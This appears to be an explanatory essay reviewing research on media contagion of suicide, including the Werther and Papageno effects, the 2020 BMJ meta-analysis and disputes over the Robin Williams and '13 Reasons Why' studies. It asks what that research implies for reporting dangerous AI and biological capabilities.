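# Media contagion research on suicide and mass shootings as a model for discussing dangerous capabilities

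## What media contagion is and why it is compared with talk of dangerous capabilities

Media contagion is an increase in a behaviour caused by media coverage of earlier cases. Researchers have studied it longest in suicide. Since the 1970s they have compared news reports with death statistics to see whether more people die in the days or weeks after a prominent story. Many researchers suspect that coverage of mass shootings has a similar effect. The World Health Organization and national agencies have used the suicide research to write guidelines for journalists on what to include in a report and what to leave out. The guidelines commonly advise telling readers where to find help. People in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

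People who study the risks of new technology now face a broadly similar problem. Suppose a laboratory finds that an AI model can help a person with little training overcome a difficulty that used to stop such people from doing something very harmful with biology. Regulators and other laboratories have good reason to know this, but reporting it could also inform people who want to cause that harm. The researcher who writes the paper and the reporter who covers it must decide whether to report the finding, how much to say, and how vividly to describe it.

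Silence can also do harm. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about biological risks, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish imagine researchers who learn that a newly discovered virus is more dangerous than anyone thought and keep quiet for fear of inspiring a weapon, so other laboratories go on handling it under the old safety rules. They also complain that calling something an "info hazard" can end a discussion without argument, because the reasons for silence might themselves be unsafe to state. Journalists who cover suicide have faced similar pressures for decades, and unlike the biologists, they can consult a large body of research.

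### The Werther and Papageno effects

Researchers use the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after media reports of a suicide. The name comes from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero dies by suicide. There is little evidence for the story that large numbers of readers across Europe copied him. No reliable suicide counts exist for the period, and old newspapers contain only a few cases that anyone linked to the book.

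Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, traces modern research on media and suicide to 1974, when the American sociologist David Phillips reported that suicides rose after the *New York Times* published stories about them. He named this the Werther effect. Before then, opinion rested mostly on impressions. In his 1897 study of suicide, Émile Durkheim accepted that some people are open to suggestion but thought imitation too rare to change a society's suicide rate, so he saw no use in stopping newspapers from printing such stories. However, a more recent meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, estimated that suicides rose by 13% in the one to two months after celebrity suicides, according to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*.

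Some reporting may have the opposite effect and protect people. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2010) proposed the newer term "Papageno effect" for this influence. In Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, Papageno becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost his beloved, until three boys remind him of other ways to cope. The term now covers a fall in suicides, or in suicidal thoughts, after stories of people who came through a crisis.

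To test either effect, researchers have to classify articles. *Is the narrative the message*, a study of 6,367 print reports in Toronto from 2011 to 2014, classified an article as potentially harmful if it described a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide together with the method. It classified an article as potentially protective if it contained at least one helpful element, such as alternatives to suicide, and no suicidal behaviour. Many ordinary reports fit neither category, such as a brief notice of a private person's suicide that leaves out the method.

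Domaradzki describes two common explanations for why people copy a stranger's suicide. The first is social learning: people pick up behaviour by watching others, and a person already in distress may come to see suicide as a way out of trouble from a report of one. The second is identification: readers copy people they admire or who resemble them in age, sex or circumstances, which would explain why celebrity suicides have so much influence. Both explanations depend on a vulnerable reader and a story about a person.

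"Contagion" of public violence can mean two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A copycat attack is modelled on a particular earlier attacker, sometimes years later. Short-term contagion is a temporary rise in the chance of any similar event in the days or weeks after one occurs. If an attack in March is followed by others within a fortnight, and such clusters occur more often than chance allows, that is evidence of short-term contagion, even if none of the later attackers mentioned the March attack. If a man carries out an attack nine years later and leaves pages of notes about the March attacker, that is a copycat attack, which weekly counts of attacks would not detect.

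### Information hazards and attention hazards

The vocabulary for the technological side of the comparison comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The harm can be trivial. When Bostrom's father missed football matches because of work, he would avoid the news so that he could enjoy the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched the game live, could never resist dropping hints that gave away the winner.

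An attention hazard is an information hazard in which drawing attention to an already known idea raises the risk. Bostrom gives the mild example of *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that Bostrom calls rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher, then British prime minister, drew attention to it by trying to ban it.

Bostrom argues that a person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and must work out which are promising, so a public warning that singles out the most potent ones makes the search easier. Defenders constantly face this problem, since the better they identify their own weak points, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. The fact that information was already public therefore does not fully answer a worry about publicizing it. But this does not show that the added risk is large. Bostrom catalogued the ways information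 can do harm and deliberately did not assess how common or serious each one is or how it compares with the benefits.

Bostrom's catalogue also lists the Werther effect, under "role model hazard", the risk that exposure to bad models will corrupt us. He places this among the risks that depend on irrationality or error, and the danger that an enemy will learn something useful among the adversarial risks. A suicide report may harm a distressed reader who had no wish to hurt anyone else, while a capability report may help a reader who already means harm and lacks an idea or a skill. Lessons from research on suicide reporting should carry over best where a capability report also offers glamour or somebody to imitate, and worst where the danger lies in the technical content.

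The harm from publication also depends on who might misuse the information. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, they probably know an easy-to-find idea already or soon will, so sharing it adds little risk and helps defenders. If the likely misusers are many and unskilled, publicising even an easy idea can be risky, because it may help some of them do what they could not have done alone. They add that late attempts at secrecy can make things worse, because a public dispute over whether a finding should have been published draws attention to it.

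### Dangerous capabilities and uplift

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system or a biological technique that could help cause mass harm. Uplift is how much better a person can do a harmful task with a tool than without it. In AI safety, "uplift" mostly refers to gains that create or increase risk, whereas researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

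*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures a model's uplift against what a determined user could already get from open documents, search engines and ordinary software. A model that can recite a textbook has a capability, but it gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. In an invented example, if 10 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 15 of 100 complete it using the internet and an AI model, the uplift is five more people in every hundred.

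*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports an actual trial of this kind, in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex but common biological procedure. Some had the internet plus ChatGPT o1, a model now several generations old, and the rest had only the internet. The pilot was too small to yield a statistically significant result either way. It still shows why uplift is harder to establish than knowledge, because a model that answers every question on paper may leave a beginner unable to do the lab work.

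Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, and it runs filters to block such requests. This classification is a precaution. Anthropic wrote of a related model from the same month that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. It judged that Opus 5.5 falls short of its higher threshold, for novel weapons, partly because the model struggled to produce new ideas.

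### Reading the statistics

Contagion researchers usually report a rate ratio, which is the rate of an event after something happens divided by the rate before. Suppose a country with a constant population records 100 suicides in the month before a famous person's death and 113 in the month after. The rate ratio is 113 ÷ 100 = 1.13, an increase of 13%. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.90 means a fall of 10%.

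Counts vary by chance, so a ratio needs a confidence interval around it. This is a range calculated in such a way that, if researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For 100 and 113 deaths the interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.48, so the data fit a fall of 14% as well as a rise of 48%. With 10,000 deaths before and 11,300 after, the ratio is still 1.13 but the interval shrinks to between 1.10 and 1.16. It no longer includes 1, and chance alone becomes a poor explanation. (The calculation assumes that each death is independent of the others, which is exactly what contagion would make false. Careful studies allow for this, and their intervals are usually wider.)

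Heterogeneity is variation in results between studies beyond what chance would produce. If five large studies find a ratio of 1.00 and five others find 1.30, the average is 1.15, which none of them found. Before relying on that average, it is sensible to ask what separates the two groups, perhaps the fame of the person who died or the country.

Domaradzki met this problem in the literature on suicide. The studies he collected differed so much in method and results that he counted them instead of pooling them. Of 98 studies, 69 found a harmful effect, 16 found none, 4 found a protective one and 9 had mixed results. This is some evidence of harm, but a small, weak study counts as much as a large one, and journals tend to be readier to publish studies that find an effect. The review also left out studies not written in English and all research on the internet and social media.

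Most of this research is not experimental. *A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism* (2023) describes the evidence on the Werther effect as largely surveys and comparisons of suicide rates before and after a media event, with experiments very rare for ethical reasons. Such comparisons use the same place at both times, without random assignment.

The Austrian research that gave the Papageno effect its name is a good example of the method. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues collected 497 articles on suicide from the country's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the week starting on publication day with the rate 14 to 8 days before publication. They skipped the week in between because television or the internet might already have carried the story. They counted only deaths in regions where the article reached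 more than a tenth of the population, and used the rest of the country as a check.

If such a comparison gives a ratio of 1.13 and the interval excludes 1, publicity may be the cause, but there are other possible explanations. Suicide rates change with the seasons, so a report that appears just as the yearly rise begins will seem to have caused it. A wave of job losses in the same week could mislead in the same way. The rise in suicides may also have led to the publicity, since newspapers then have more suicides to write about. And figures for a whole region cannot show whether anyone who died had seen the article.

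The Austrian team adjusted for the month and for the newspaper, which addresses part of the problem but does not rule out reverse causation. Domaradzki concludes that the link between reporting and suicide is causal. He may well be right, but a before-and-after comparison is not enough to show it. The conclusion also needs support from comparisons with places that did not get the story, evidence of larger rises where coverage was heavier, and experiments on outcomes mild enough to test.

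### Four questions for the evidence

Suicide provides far more data than mass shootings for testing whether publicity causes copying or whether coverage and copying rise together for some other reason. Mass shootings are rare, so estimates about them have wide confidence intervals.

Leaving out a method, a name or a photograph deprives the public of some information, so each omission needs its own justification. A finding that coverage in general does harm is not enough, because it does not show which features of a report cause the harm.

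Journalists may ignore reporting guidelines. Even if they follow them faithfully, the number of deaths may not change, so a study of newspaper pages can measure the guidelines' effect on reporting but not on deaths.

It is unclear whether any of this holds when the thing publicised is a capability instead of an act. Readers of a suicide report can identify with the person it describes, but a report that an AI model could help with a dangerous task often has nobody in it to identify with. No public register counts the people who took up a dangerous project after reading about one, so the method that produced most of the suicide findings has no direct equivalent.

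## Suicide statistics before and after news reports

*The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), in which David Phillips named the Werther effect, depends on an estimate of how many people would have died by suicide in a given month if a particular story had never run. Phillips listed the 35 suicide stories that reached the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 and compared each with national monthly death counts.

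A suicide made the front page at the start of November 1965. To estimate how many suicides to expect that month, Phillips averaged the US totals for November 1964 (1,639) and November 1966 (1,665), which gave 1,652. The actual number was 1,710, or 58 more than expected. Averaging the same month from the years on either side removes the seasonal cycle and any steady trend. When a story ran after the 23rd, he looked at the following month instead, because he assumed that imitation would last about two weeks.

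Some stories coincided, leaving 33 comparisons. Suicides rose in 26 of them and fell in 7. If the stories made no difference, a rise would be about as likely as a fall, and chance would produce 26 or more rises only about 7 times in 10,000. Phillips counted 2,034 more suicides than expected, about 58 per story, over the month of each story and the month after.

In much of the paper, Phillips tries to rule out causes other than the stories. He found no excess suicides in the month before publication. When a story appeared in the first half of a month, 98% of the extra deaths fell in that month, and when it appeared later, more than half fell in the next one. To test whether grief explained the rises, he looked at the deaths of eight American presidents, who were better known and more admired than most people on his list. Suicides rose after five of those deaths and fell after three, which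 is about what chance would give. If the extra deaths would have happened soon anyway, as Durkheim had supposed, suicides should have dipped in the following months, but they did not. Phillips conceded that the stories might still have brought some deaths forward by years.

His evidence that suicides rise more after greater publicity rests on few stories. The average rise grew steadily with the number of days a story spent on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, from 25 deaths for none to 198 for four. But 30 of the 35 stories had either no days or one, and those two groups barely differ (25 and 29). The rest of the increase depends on five stories, and the only one that lasted four days was the death of Marilyn Monroe. A comparison with Britain has the same problem. Suicides in England and Wales fell by an average of 2.7% after American front-page stories that the London *Daily Mirror*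 left off its own front page, and rose by 13.5% after the two it put there.

### Early objections

Phillips's method of averaging two years removes a steady trend but not the effect of a recession. If prominent people, like others, are more likely to kill themselves in a recession, front-page suicides and national suicides will rise together without either causing the other. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) tested this by extending Phillips's data to 1977 and adding controls for the season, war and the average length of unemployment. The link between front-page suicides and the national rate was no longer significant. When the analysis covered only celebrities, however, suicides rose significantly in the month after the death.

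Monthly counts are also crude because they include some deaths from before the story appeared. Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, used daily counts to study television news. They found that suicides rose only after the broadcasts, probably for no more than 10 days. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) reported 1,666 teenage suicides in the week or so after 38 television stories from 1973 to 1979, compared with 1,555 expected. The rise was larger when more networks carried the story.

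That result did not hold in a longer run of data. Kessler, Downey and Stipp (1989), in *Network television news stories about suicide*, examined every suicide story on network television news from 1973 to 1984. They found no reliable link between the stories and adult suicides at any point. Among teenagers, there were more suicides than expected after the broadcasts until 1980, and fewer than expected from 1981. Networks may have changed how they covered suicide around 1981, or teenagers may have changed how they responded. It is at least as likely that the earlier pattern was partly chance, because real effects seldom change sign in a single year.

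These studies, like the Austrian research, cannot show that the people who died had seen the story. Niederkrotenthaler, Fu and colleagues note in *Changes In Suicide Rates Following Media Reports On Celebrity Suicide* that studies of individual readers avoid this problem but usually measure attitudes or self-reported intentions rather than deaths. They pooled ten population studies covering 98 celebrity suicides and estimated 0.26 more suicides per 100,000 people in the month after a report.

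### The 2020 meta-analysis

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, published by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues in the *BMJ* in 2020, is the largest careful attempt to estimate the size of the effect. The team narrowed 8,823 search results to 31 studies, published between 1974 and 2019. Each study counted suicides before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of no more than two months. They graded the studies for risk of bias, based mostly on how well each study accounted for trends, seasons and other possible causes. None received the lowest risk rating overall. The main analyses used the 20 studies at moderate risk, and the team then added the weaker studies as a check.

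| What the news reported | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | With weaker studies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide: effect on all suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 1.10 (1.06 to 1.14) |
| A celebrity's suicide and its method: effect on suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 1.32 (1.19 to 1.47) |
| Anything about suicide: effect of each extra article on all suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1.002 (0.999 to 1.005) |

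The first two results cover a median of 28 days after the report. Suicides by the method in the news rose by 30%, and total suicides rose too. If people who would have died anyway had simply switched to that method, the total would not have changed, so switching cannot fully explain the 30% rise.

The University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020) converts the 13% increase into deaths. In 2018, 6,507 people died by suicide in the United Kingdom, or 542 a month. An increase of 13% on the monthly figure is about 70 people, and the interval from 8% to 18% gives a range of roughly 43 to 98. These numbers apply to one month after one widely reported celebrity death, and it would be wrong to multiply them by the number of minor public figures who die in a year. *Suicide and the media* also reports that visits to an online reference page about one method rose sixfold on the day the press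 gave details of a British television presenter's death. The page already existed, so this is a small, measurable case of an attention hazard.

### Why the result for general reporting matters

The third row of the table covers all reporting on suicide, including reports on celebrities, reports on private individuals and articles about suicide as a social problem. Each additional article was associated with a change of 0.2%, and the interval includes no change. The pooled studies therefore found no measurable effect of reporting on suicide in general. This result doesn't support the view that any public mention of suicide is dangerous, and a newspaper that stopped covering the subject altogether would be going well beyond the evidence.

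The ratio of 1.002 doesn't prove that ordinary coverage is harmless, because it measures the effect of a single article. The celebrity studies in the rows above compare periods with and without a famous death, which may generate hundreds of articles. If the effect multiplies from article to article, 50 more articles would give a ratio of about 1.11, with an interval from roughly 0.86 to 1.49, which is consistent with either substantial harm or substantial benefit. The five studies behind the estimate also had a median follow-up of one day, and most came from the same part of the world.

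The average may also combine opposite effects. The studies searched for words such as "suicide" and counted every match, so a detailed account of a death counted the same as an interview with somebody who had recovered from a crisis. None of the studies in the meta-analysis sorted articles by whether they followed reporting guidelines. *Are news reports of suicide contagious?* examined six American cities over four months in 1993 and found different associations by age and medium. Local television news was associated with more suicides among people under 25 and fewer among people aged 25 to 44, while newspaper reports were associated with more among young people and those over 44. Overall, the coverage was associated with a rise in suicides. The decrease was unexpected and appeared in only one age group, so it should carry little weight until another study replicates it.

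The contrast between the rows fits the idea that harm comes from particular kinds of story rather than from the subject itself, but it does not establish which features of a story are responsible. The figure for method comes closest, because we would expect suicides by the reported method to rise if readers were taking up that detail.

### How far to trust the 13%

Results vary widely across the studies of celebrity deaths. Heterogeneity (I²) in the review's celebrity analysis was 83.5%, where values around 75% count as high. Differences in the type of celebrity may explain some of this variation. The ratio was 1.17 in six studies of entertainers and 1.08 in eight studies of other or mixed celebrities. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that some of the "celebrities" were regional politicians whom most of the population had probably never heard of.

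However, most of the studies of entertainers also examined a single death, and the team could not separate the effects of the two characteristics. The way researchers chose which deaths to study could also explain the result. They may write about a particular death because they have already noticed a rise in suicides after it, and studies chosen this way will show larger effects than studies of a list of deaths drawn up in advance.

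The other main worry is publication bias. When researchers plot each study's result against its precision, the less precise studies should scatter evenly around the average, forming a funnel. The funnel for celebrity suicides was lopsided (P = 0.01 in a test for asymmetry), with a gap where studies with small or null effects should have been. If such studies were done but not published, the 13% estimate is too high. The funnel for deaths by the same method looked even, though a test on 11 studies can easily miss a moderate bias.

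Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about Robin Williams. Keeping only the best of the three lowered the ratio from 1.13 to 1.10, and adding the weaker studies to the full set also gave 1.10. Suicides probably rise by about 10% after the suicide of a very famous person and by less after others, though the true increases may be somewhat smaller because some studies may never have been published.

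Sceptics often cite an older tally by Steven Stack, who later joined the 2020 team. Of 55 studies of non-fictional reports, only 36% found a Werther effect. Domaradzki counted 69 of 98, or about 70%, which shows how much such tallies depend on which studies are included. Stack set no clear criteria for inclusion, did not grade the quality of the studies and recorded only whether suicides rose, not by how much. Still, 36% is far more than chance alone would produce if coverage had no effect and journals published every result. It is also too low for every suicide story to reliably lead to more deaths.

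### After the death of Robin Williams

The American actor Robin Williams died on 11 August 2014. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, used monthly US suicide counts from 1999 to July 2014 to forecast the rest of that year, assuming that the seasonal pattern and recent trend would continue. They predicted 16,849 suicides from August to December. The actual number was 18,690, an excess of 1,841.

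The paper gives the increase as 9.85%, which is the excess as a share of the deaths that occurred. Measured against the forecast, as in a rate ratio, it is 10.9%. Deaths by the method that news reports had described rose by 32.3%, to about 1,350 above the forecast, which is roughly three-quarters of the whole excess. Deaths by all other methods together rose by 3.1%. A general cause of despair, such as a worsening economy, would not obviously favour one method, so this concentration in one method is the strongest evidence in the study that news of Williams's death played a part.

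Other details fit less well. The largest number of extra deaths, 577, was among people aged 30 to 44, although Williams was 63. Suicides also stayed near the top of the model's predicted range throughout 2015, long after the coverage had ended, so the choice of baseline matters. Fink and colleagues calculated that Phillips's old method, which averages the same month in 2013 and 2015, would have predicted 3,746 suicides for August 2014, while their model predicted 3,586. The actual count was 4,003, so the excess for that month is either 257 or 417. They consider Phillips's average too high, and their model had forecast late 2013 accurately. But if an unrelated cause began to push suicides up in the second half of 2014, their forecast is too low and that cause accounts for some of the 1,841 extra deaths. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain the coverage caused the extra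 deaths.

Studies in Canada and Australia also found rises of about 10%. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021) applied a similar model in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* and found 2,051 suicides from August to December 2014 against 1,949 expected, which is not a significant difference. This is partly because the excess of 102 deaths is only about 5%, and a rise of that size is hard to tell from chance in a population smaller than America's. The true effect in England and Wales may also have been smaller than in America, or absent.

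Pitman and colleagues consider several explanations and endorse none. Based on ticket sales, Williams may have been less popular in Britain, but British obituaries described a lasting following. British reporting may have been more restrained, but other journalists criticised it sharply at the time, and nobody had measured its quality. Coroners may also have recorded some suicides in a way that kept them out of the statistics.

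#### A contagion model of celebrity deaths

Before-and-after comparisons can show how many more suicides than expected followed a news report, but not how the increase arose. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) used a method from infectious disease research to study this in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*. Their model divides the American population into people who are thinking about suicide and people who are not, and tracks the fading public memory of those who have died by suicide. In the model, people begin having suicidal thoughts for ordinary reasons, such as illness or loss, and also through exposure to that memory or contact with others who are having such thoughts. The memory can also make death by suicide more likely among people already at risk.

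The team fitted the model to weekly deaths and to calls to what is now the 988 crisis line, both for Williams's death and for the deaths of the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain, three days apart, in June 2018. After Williams's death, the rate at which the memory of the dead affected people already having suicidal thoughts tripled. The rate at which it drew in people without such thoughts rose more than a thousandfold. Both increases were about half as large in 2018. In both cases the contagion rates returned to normal after two weeks, but the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed higher for longer.

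Two weeks is close to what Phillips assumed in 1974 and to the 10-day limit he and Bollen found in daily data, but it is hard to reconcile with an excess that lasted five months. A short burst could lead to some later deaths among people whose suicidal thoughts persisted, but it does not easily explain high counts through all of 2015.

The model assumes that contagion exists, so it is not independent evidence for it. Shaman and colleagues assumed that contagion causes 10% of suicides in ordinary times, which is near the top of a published range of 0.8% to 10.3%. That range describes clusters of suicides among young people, and clusters are not the same as contagion. The estimates changed little when the team varied their fixed assumptions, though a model with a different structure might give different estimates. Calls to a crisis line can also rise because news reports give its number, so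 the calls may partly measure people seeking help.

### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

The 2020 review left out fiction, where there is less evidence and the arguments have been fiercer. Phillips had reported that suicides in American soap operas led to real deaths. He took the episode dates from newspaper summaries, and Kessler (1984) found that 8 of the 13 dates were wrong. With the correct dates and daily counts, the link disappeared. A before-and-after study needs the correct dividing date, and the argument about "13 Reasons Why" involved a similar problem.

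Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenage girl who kills herself, on 31 March 2017. Two years later, Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues published the first national estimate of how suicides changed after the release. Courthouse News reported that 190 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in April 2017, about 40 more than usual and a rate nearly 30% above that of the preceding years. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Suicide Rates Spike Nationally Among Youth After “13 Reasons Why” Release* (2019) estimated about 195 excess deaths in this age group over the nine months after the release and reported no significant association among adults. The rise was confined to boys, although Bridge's team had expected girls to be more affected because the main character is a girl.

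Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, examined that oddity. Romer, who had co-written the six-city study of local news, was not sceptical about contagion in general. He removed the long-term trend from the same monthly figures and found the same rise among boys in April, but also an equally large rise in March, before the series was released. He found no overall effect across the three months after the release. Among girls, he found a small increase in April that might have been due to chance.

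In *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied that they had allowed for trends and that Romer had ignored seasonal variation. They said Netflix had run trailers aimed at young people throughout March, so March was a poor example of a month without exposure. They also pointed to a male character in the series who attempts suicide, and to a separate study that found an increase among both boys and girls up to age 19.

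Romer replied in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020) that a trailer would have to be as contagious as the programme itself. Twitter discussion of the series grew in April, and searches for suicide-related topics did not rise noticeably until about a week after the release. He also argued that Bridge's forecasting method could project only a linear trend, while suicide among boys had been rising at an increasing rate. A linear forecast would fall further below that trend each month and make it look like an excess.

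Both sides agree that more boys died by suicide in April 2017 than expected from the preceding years. Romer's criticism of the total of 195 is well founded, because that total depends on a forecast for nine months of a year in which suicide among young men was rising steeply. Resolving the question about March requires weekly counts, as he proposed, because a rise early in the month would mean something very different from a rise late in the month.

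Later reviews have not settled the disagreement. Ferguson's *13 Reasons Why Not* (2019) reviewed population data and smaller experiments and concluded that current data do not support contagion from fiction. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) criticized an earlier null meta-analysis, evidently Ferguson's, for combining experiments with population statistics, combining suicides with symptoms of depression, and missing several key studies. It reanalyzed the original data to treat the month before the release separately, and found a pooled ratio of 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27).

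Their estimate is also weak. It comes from two studies, one American and one Canadian, both about "13 Reasons Why" and both led by members of the team that pooled them. The funnel plot suggested publication bias, and the four other studies of suicide were not strong enough for the main analysis. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles about the series, found reports of harm among vulnerable viewers and reports that other viewers became more willing to seek help, but concluded that the studies' methods were too limited to establish a cause. Fiction may well cause some suicides, but the evidence is much weaker than for news of celebrity suicides.

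### Methods that the news made known

The 2020 review also excluded 19 studies of news reports on emerging suicide methods, which may matter more than any of these for dangerous capabilities. In parts of East Asia, for example, a once-rare method became much more common, and researchers have examined the role of news coverage. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left out any new method that accounted for under 5% of suicides before the reports began. They added that studies of such methods usually follow deaths for longer, and that effects beyond two months might not come from imitation in the usual sense.

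The rate ratio for one suicide method can be large even when total suicides rise little. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 suicides a month, 5 are by a little-known method. News reports make the method familiar, and two years later it accounts for 50 deaths a month. Its rate ratio is 10, which would dominate a meta-analysis that averaged it with ratios like 1.3. Yet total suicides have risen by at most 4.5%, and by less if some of those people would otherwise have died in another way. A study covering only the first two months would have measured only the start of the increase.

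The exclusion means the 13% and 30% figures apply to familiar methods. When a newspaper names the method in a celebrity's death, nearly all its readers already know of the method, and the report brings it to mind for a while. Coverage of a new method gives some readers an option they did not have. They do not forget it when the story drops out of the news, so there is no reason to expect the effect to fade within two weeks.

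A report that an AI model or a laboratory technique can now do something dangerous resembles coverage of a new suicide method in that almost no one was attempting it beforehand, the news is that it can be done at all, and the knowledge is permanent. Evidence that contagion after a celebrity's suicide passes quickly is therefore little reassurance about publishing a capability. Any delayed effect would also be harder to trace back to the report.

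The resemblance is limited because the East Asian method spread in a population where many people were already considering suicide, and it required no rare expertise. Far fewer people want to cause mass harm, and most dangerous capabilities still require skill, equipment and time, so knowing that something is possible may do little to help a reader cause harm. The two cases will grow more alike if tools that supply that skill become widely available.

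## Experiments on readers of suicide stories

Unlike population studies, experiments let researchers know who read which story. They randomly assign each volunteer to read a suicide story or another text of similar length, then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in age, mood or past illness. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts are the likely cause.

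Experiments cannot measure deaths. In the United Kingdom, a celebrity's suicide is followed by roughly one extra death in a month for every million residents, and no laboratory could recruit enough readers to detect that, even if an ethics committee allowed it. Researchers instead use questionnaires about suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), and for safety they sometimes turn away the volunteers at greatest risk. Most people who think about suicide do not attempt it, so a change in ideation is only an indirect guide to deaths.

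### Three explanations for copying

Pitman and colleagues mention three ways a report might lead to another suicide. Readers may identify with the person who died. Widespread coverage may normalise suicide as a way of dealing with trouble. Details of a method may make it come to mind more easily, which researchers call cognitive availability.

Some experimental evidence suggests that identification matters. Till, Strauss and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content*, randomly assigned 95 adults in Vienna to watch one of three films. The first ended with the main character's suicide. In the second, the main character overcame a suicidal crisis but then died of a heart attack, and in the third he recovered and fell in love. Among viewers of the first film who had above-average suicidality scores beforehand, the mean score rose from 97 to 104. The team had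 excluded anyone who scored 106 or more before the film. Scores rose most among vulnerable viewers who identified strongly with the character.

That subgroup, however, appears to have contained only 11 people, judging from the averages reported for it and for the film's other viewers. Random assignment supports a comparison of all participants across the three films, and changes in suicidality did not differ significantly between the films. The team could not randomly assign how closely viewers identified with the character, and those who felt closest had been more suicidal before the film began and may have differed in other ways too.

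*Media effects on suicide methods*, a study of Hong Kong, notes that earlier researchers observed copycat suicides when readers were similar to the person in the news, and rarely after reports on ordinary people. But similarity cannot fully explain the copying, since the age group with the most extra deaths after Robin Williams's suicide was much younger than he was.

The evidence for normalisation is mostly indirect. Caitlin Williams's *Effects of repeated exposure to graphic suicide news articles* (2019) cites surveys in which people who saw suicide as normal were at greater risk of it, but this could just as well mean that suicidal people come to see suicide as more acceptable. In the Austrian study that introduced the Papageno effect, articles that referred to a suicide "epidemic" preceded rises in suicide, but the association was no longer significant after the team adjusted for other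 features of the articles.

The best support for cognitive availability comes from outside the laboratory, including the 30% rise in deaths by a method that the news had reported, which it would predict. *A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism* also describes interviews with people who had survived attempts by a newly publicised method, nearly all of whom had learned of it from the press. Their accounts cannot establish what they would have done without that knowledge. A direct experiment would be unethical, because it would mean giving vulnerable people information about a method and waiting to see what they did. Questionnaires would probably miss the effect too, because knowing a method may change what people do in a crisis without making more people suicidal.

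### Graphic articles and student readers

If harmful reporting works by changing what readers think and feel, graphic articles should shift readers' survey answers at least slightly. Experiments with news articles have mostly not found such a shift.

In *Dangerous Words* (2015), Anestis, Bryan and colleagues gave 273 students one of three texts: an article that broke the reporting guidelines, the same article with the violations removed, or an account of a death from cancer. Readers of the original article were no more upset than the others, immediately or during the following month. Among students who had previously had suicidal thoughts, those who read the original article rated their own chance of a future attempt lower than the other groups did. The team concluded that some guidelines may be unnecessary.

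Williams points out that this article was an unusual test because it was a feature with facts about suicide and its prevention, rather than a report of a recent local death. An earlier experiment by Williams and Tracy Witte used a news article and also found no effect, but the article was bland and they had excluded anyone with a past suicide attempt. They also tested a version that added advice on prevention and sources of help, which made no measurable difference.

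The 2019 experiment was designed to make any harm easier to detect. Some of the 420 undergraduates read four suicide articles in a row, with graphic descriptions or photographs of the scene, while the rest read neutral news. Every suicide article was about someone close to the readers' age, and one was about a student at their university. The suicide articles lowered positive mood but did not change suicidal ideation, depression, attitudes to suicide or scores on a test of unconscious associations with death. Students with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts responded no differently. In *Effects of exposure to multiple, graphic suicide news articles*, Williams, Gauthier and Witte reported the same result and called for more research on how imitation might work.

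These findings count against the view that every detailed report is dangerous, but they do not refute the population studies. If Williams split the 420 students evenly, the experiment would have missed a true difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) nearly half the time. The students also read about strangers in a single sitting, while the best population evidence concerns famous people whose deaths fill the news for days. Coverage that is harmless to almost everyone can still contribute to one death per million. Part of the population effect may also have some other cause, and the experiments are a reason to take that possibility more seriously.

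### Stories of hope and recovery

The first evidence for the Papageno effect was observational. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, the Austrian team found that 26 of its 497 newspaper articles focused on someone who had thought about suicide but not acted on it. In one, the singer Tom Jones recalled considering suicide before his first hit. Suicides tended to fall after such articles. When the team sorted all the articles into four types, only those about mastering a crisis were followed by a fall in suicides, which averaged 0.08 per 100,000 people in a week. Across all articles, suicides rose by an average of 0.04 per 100,000.

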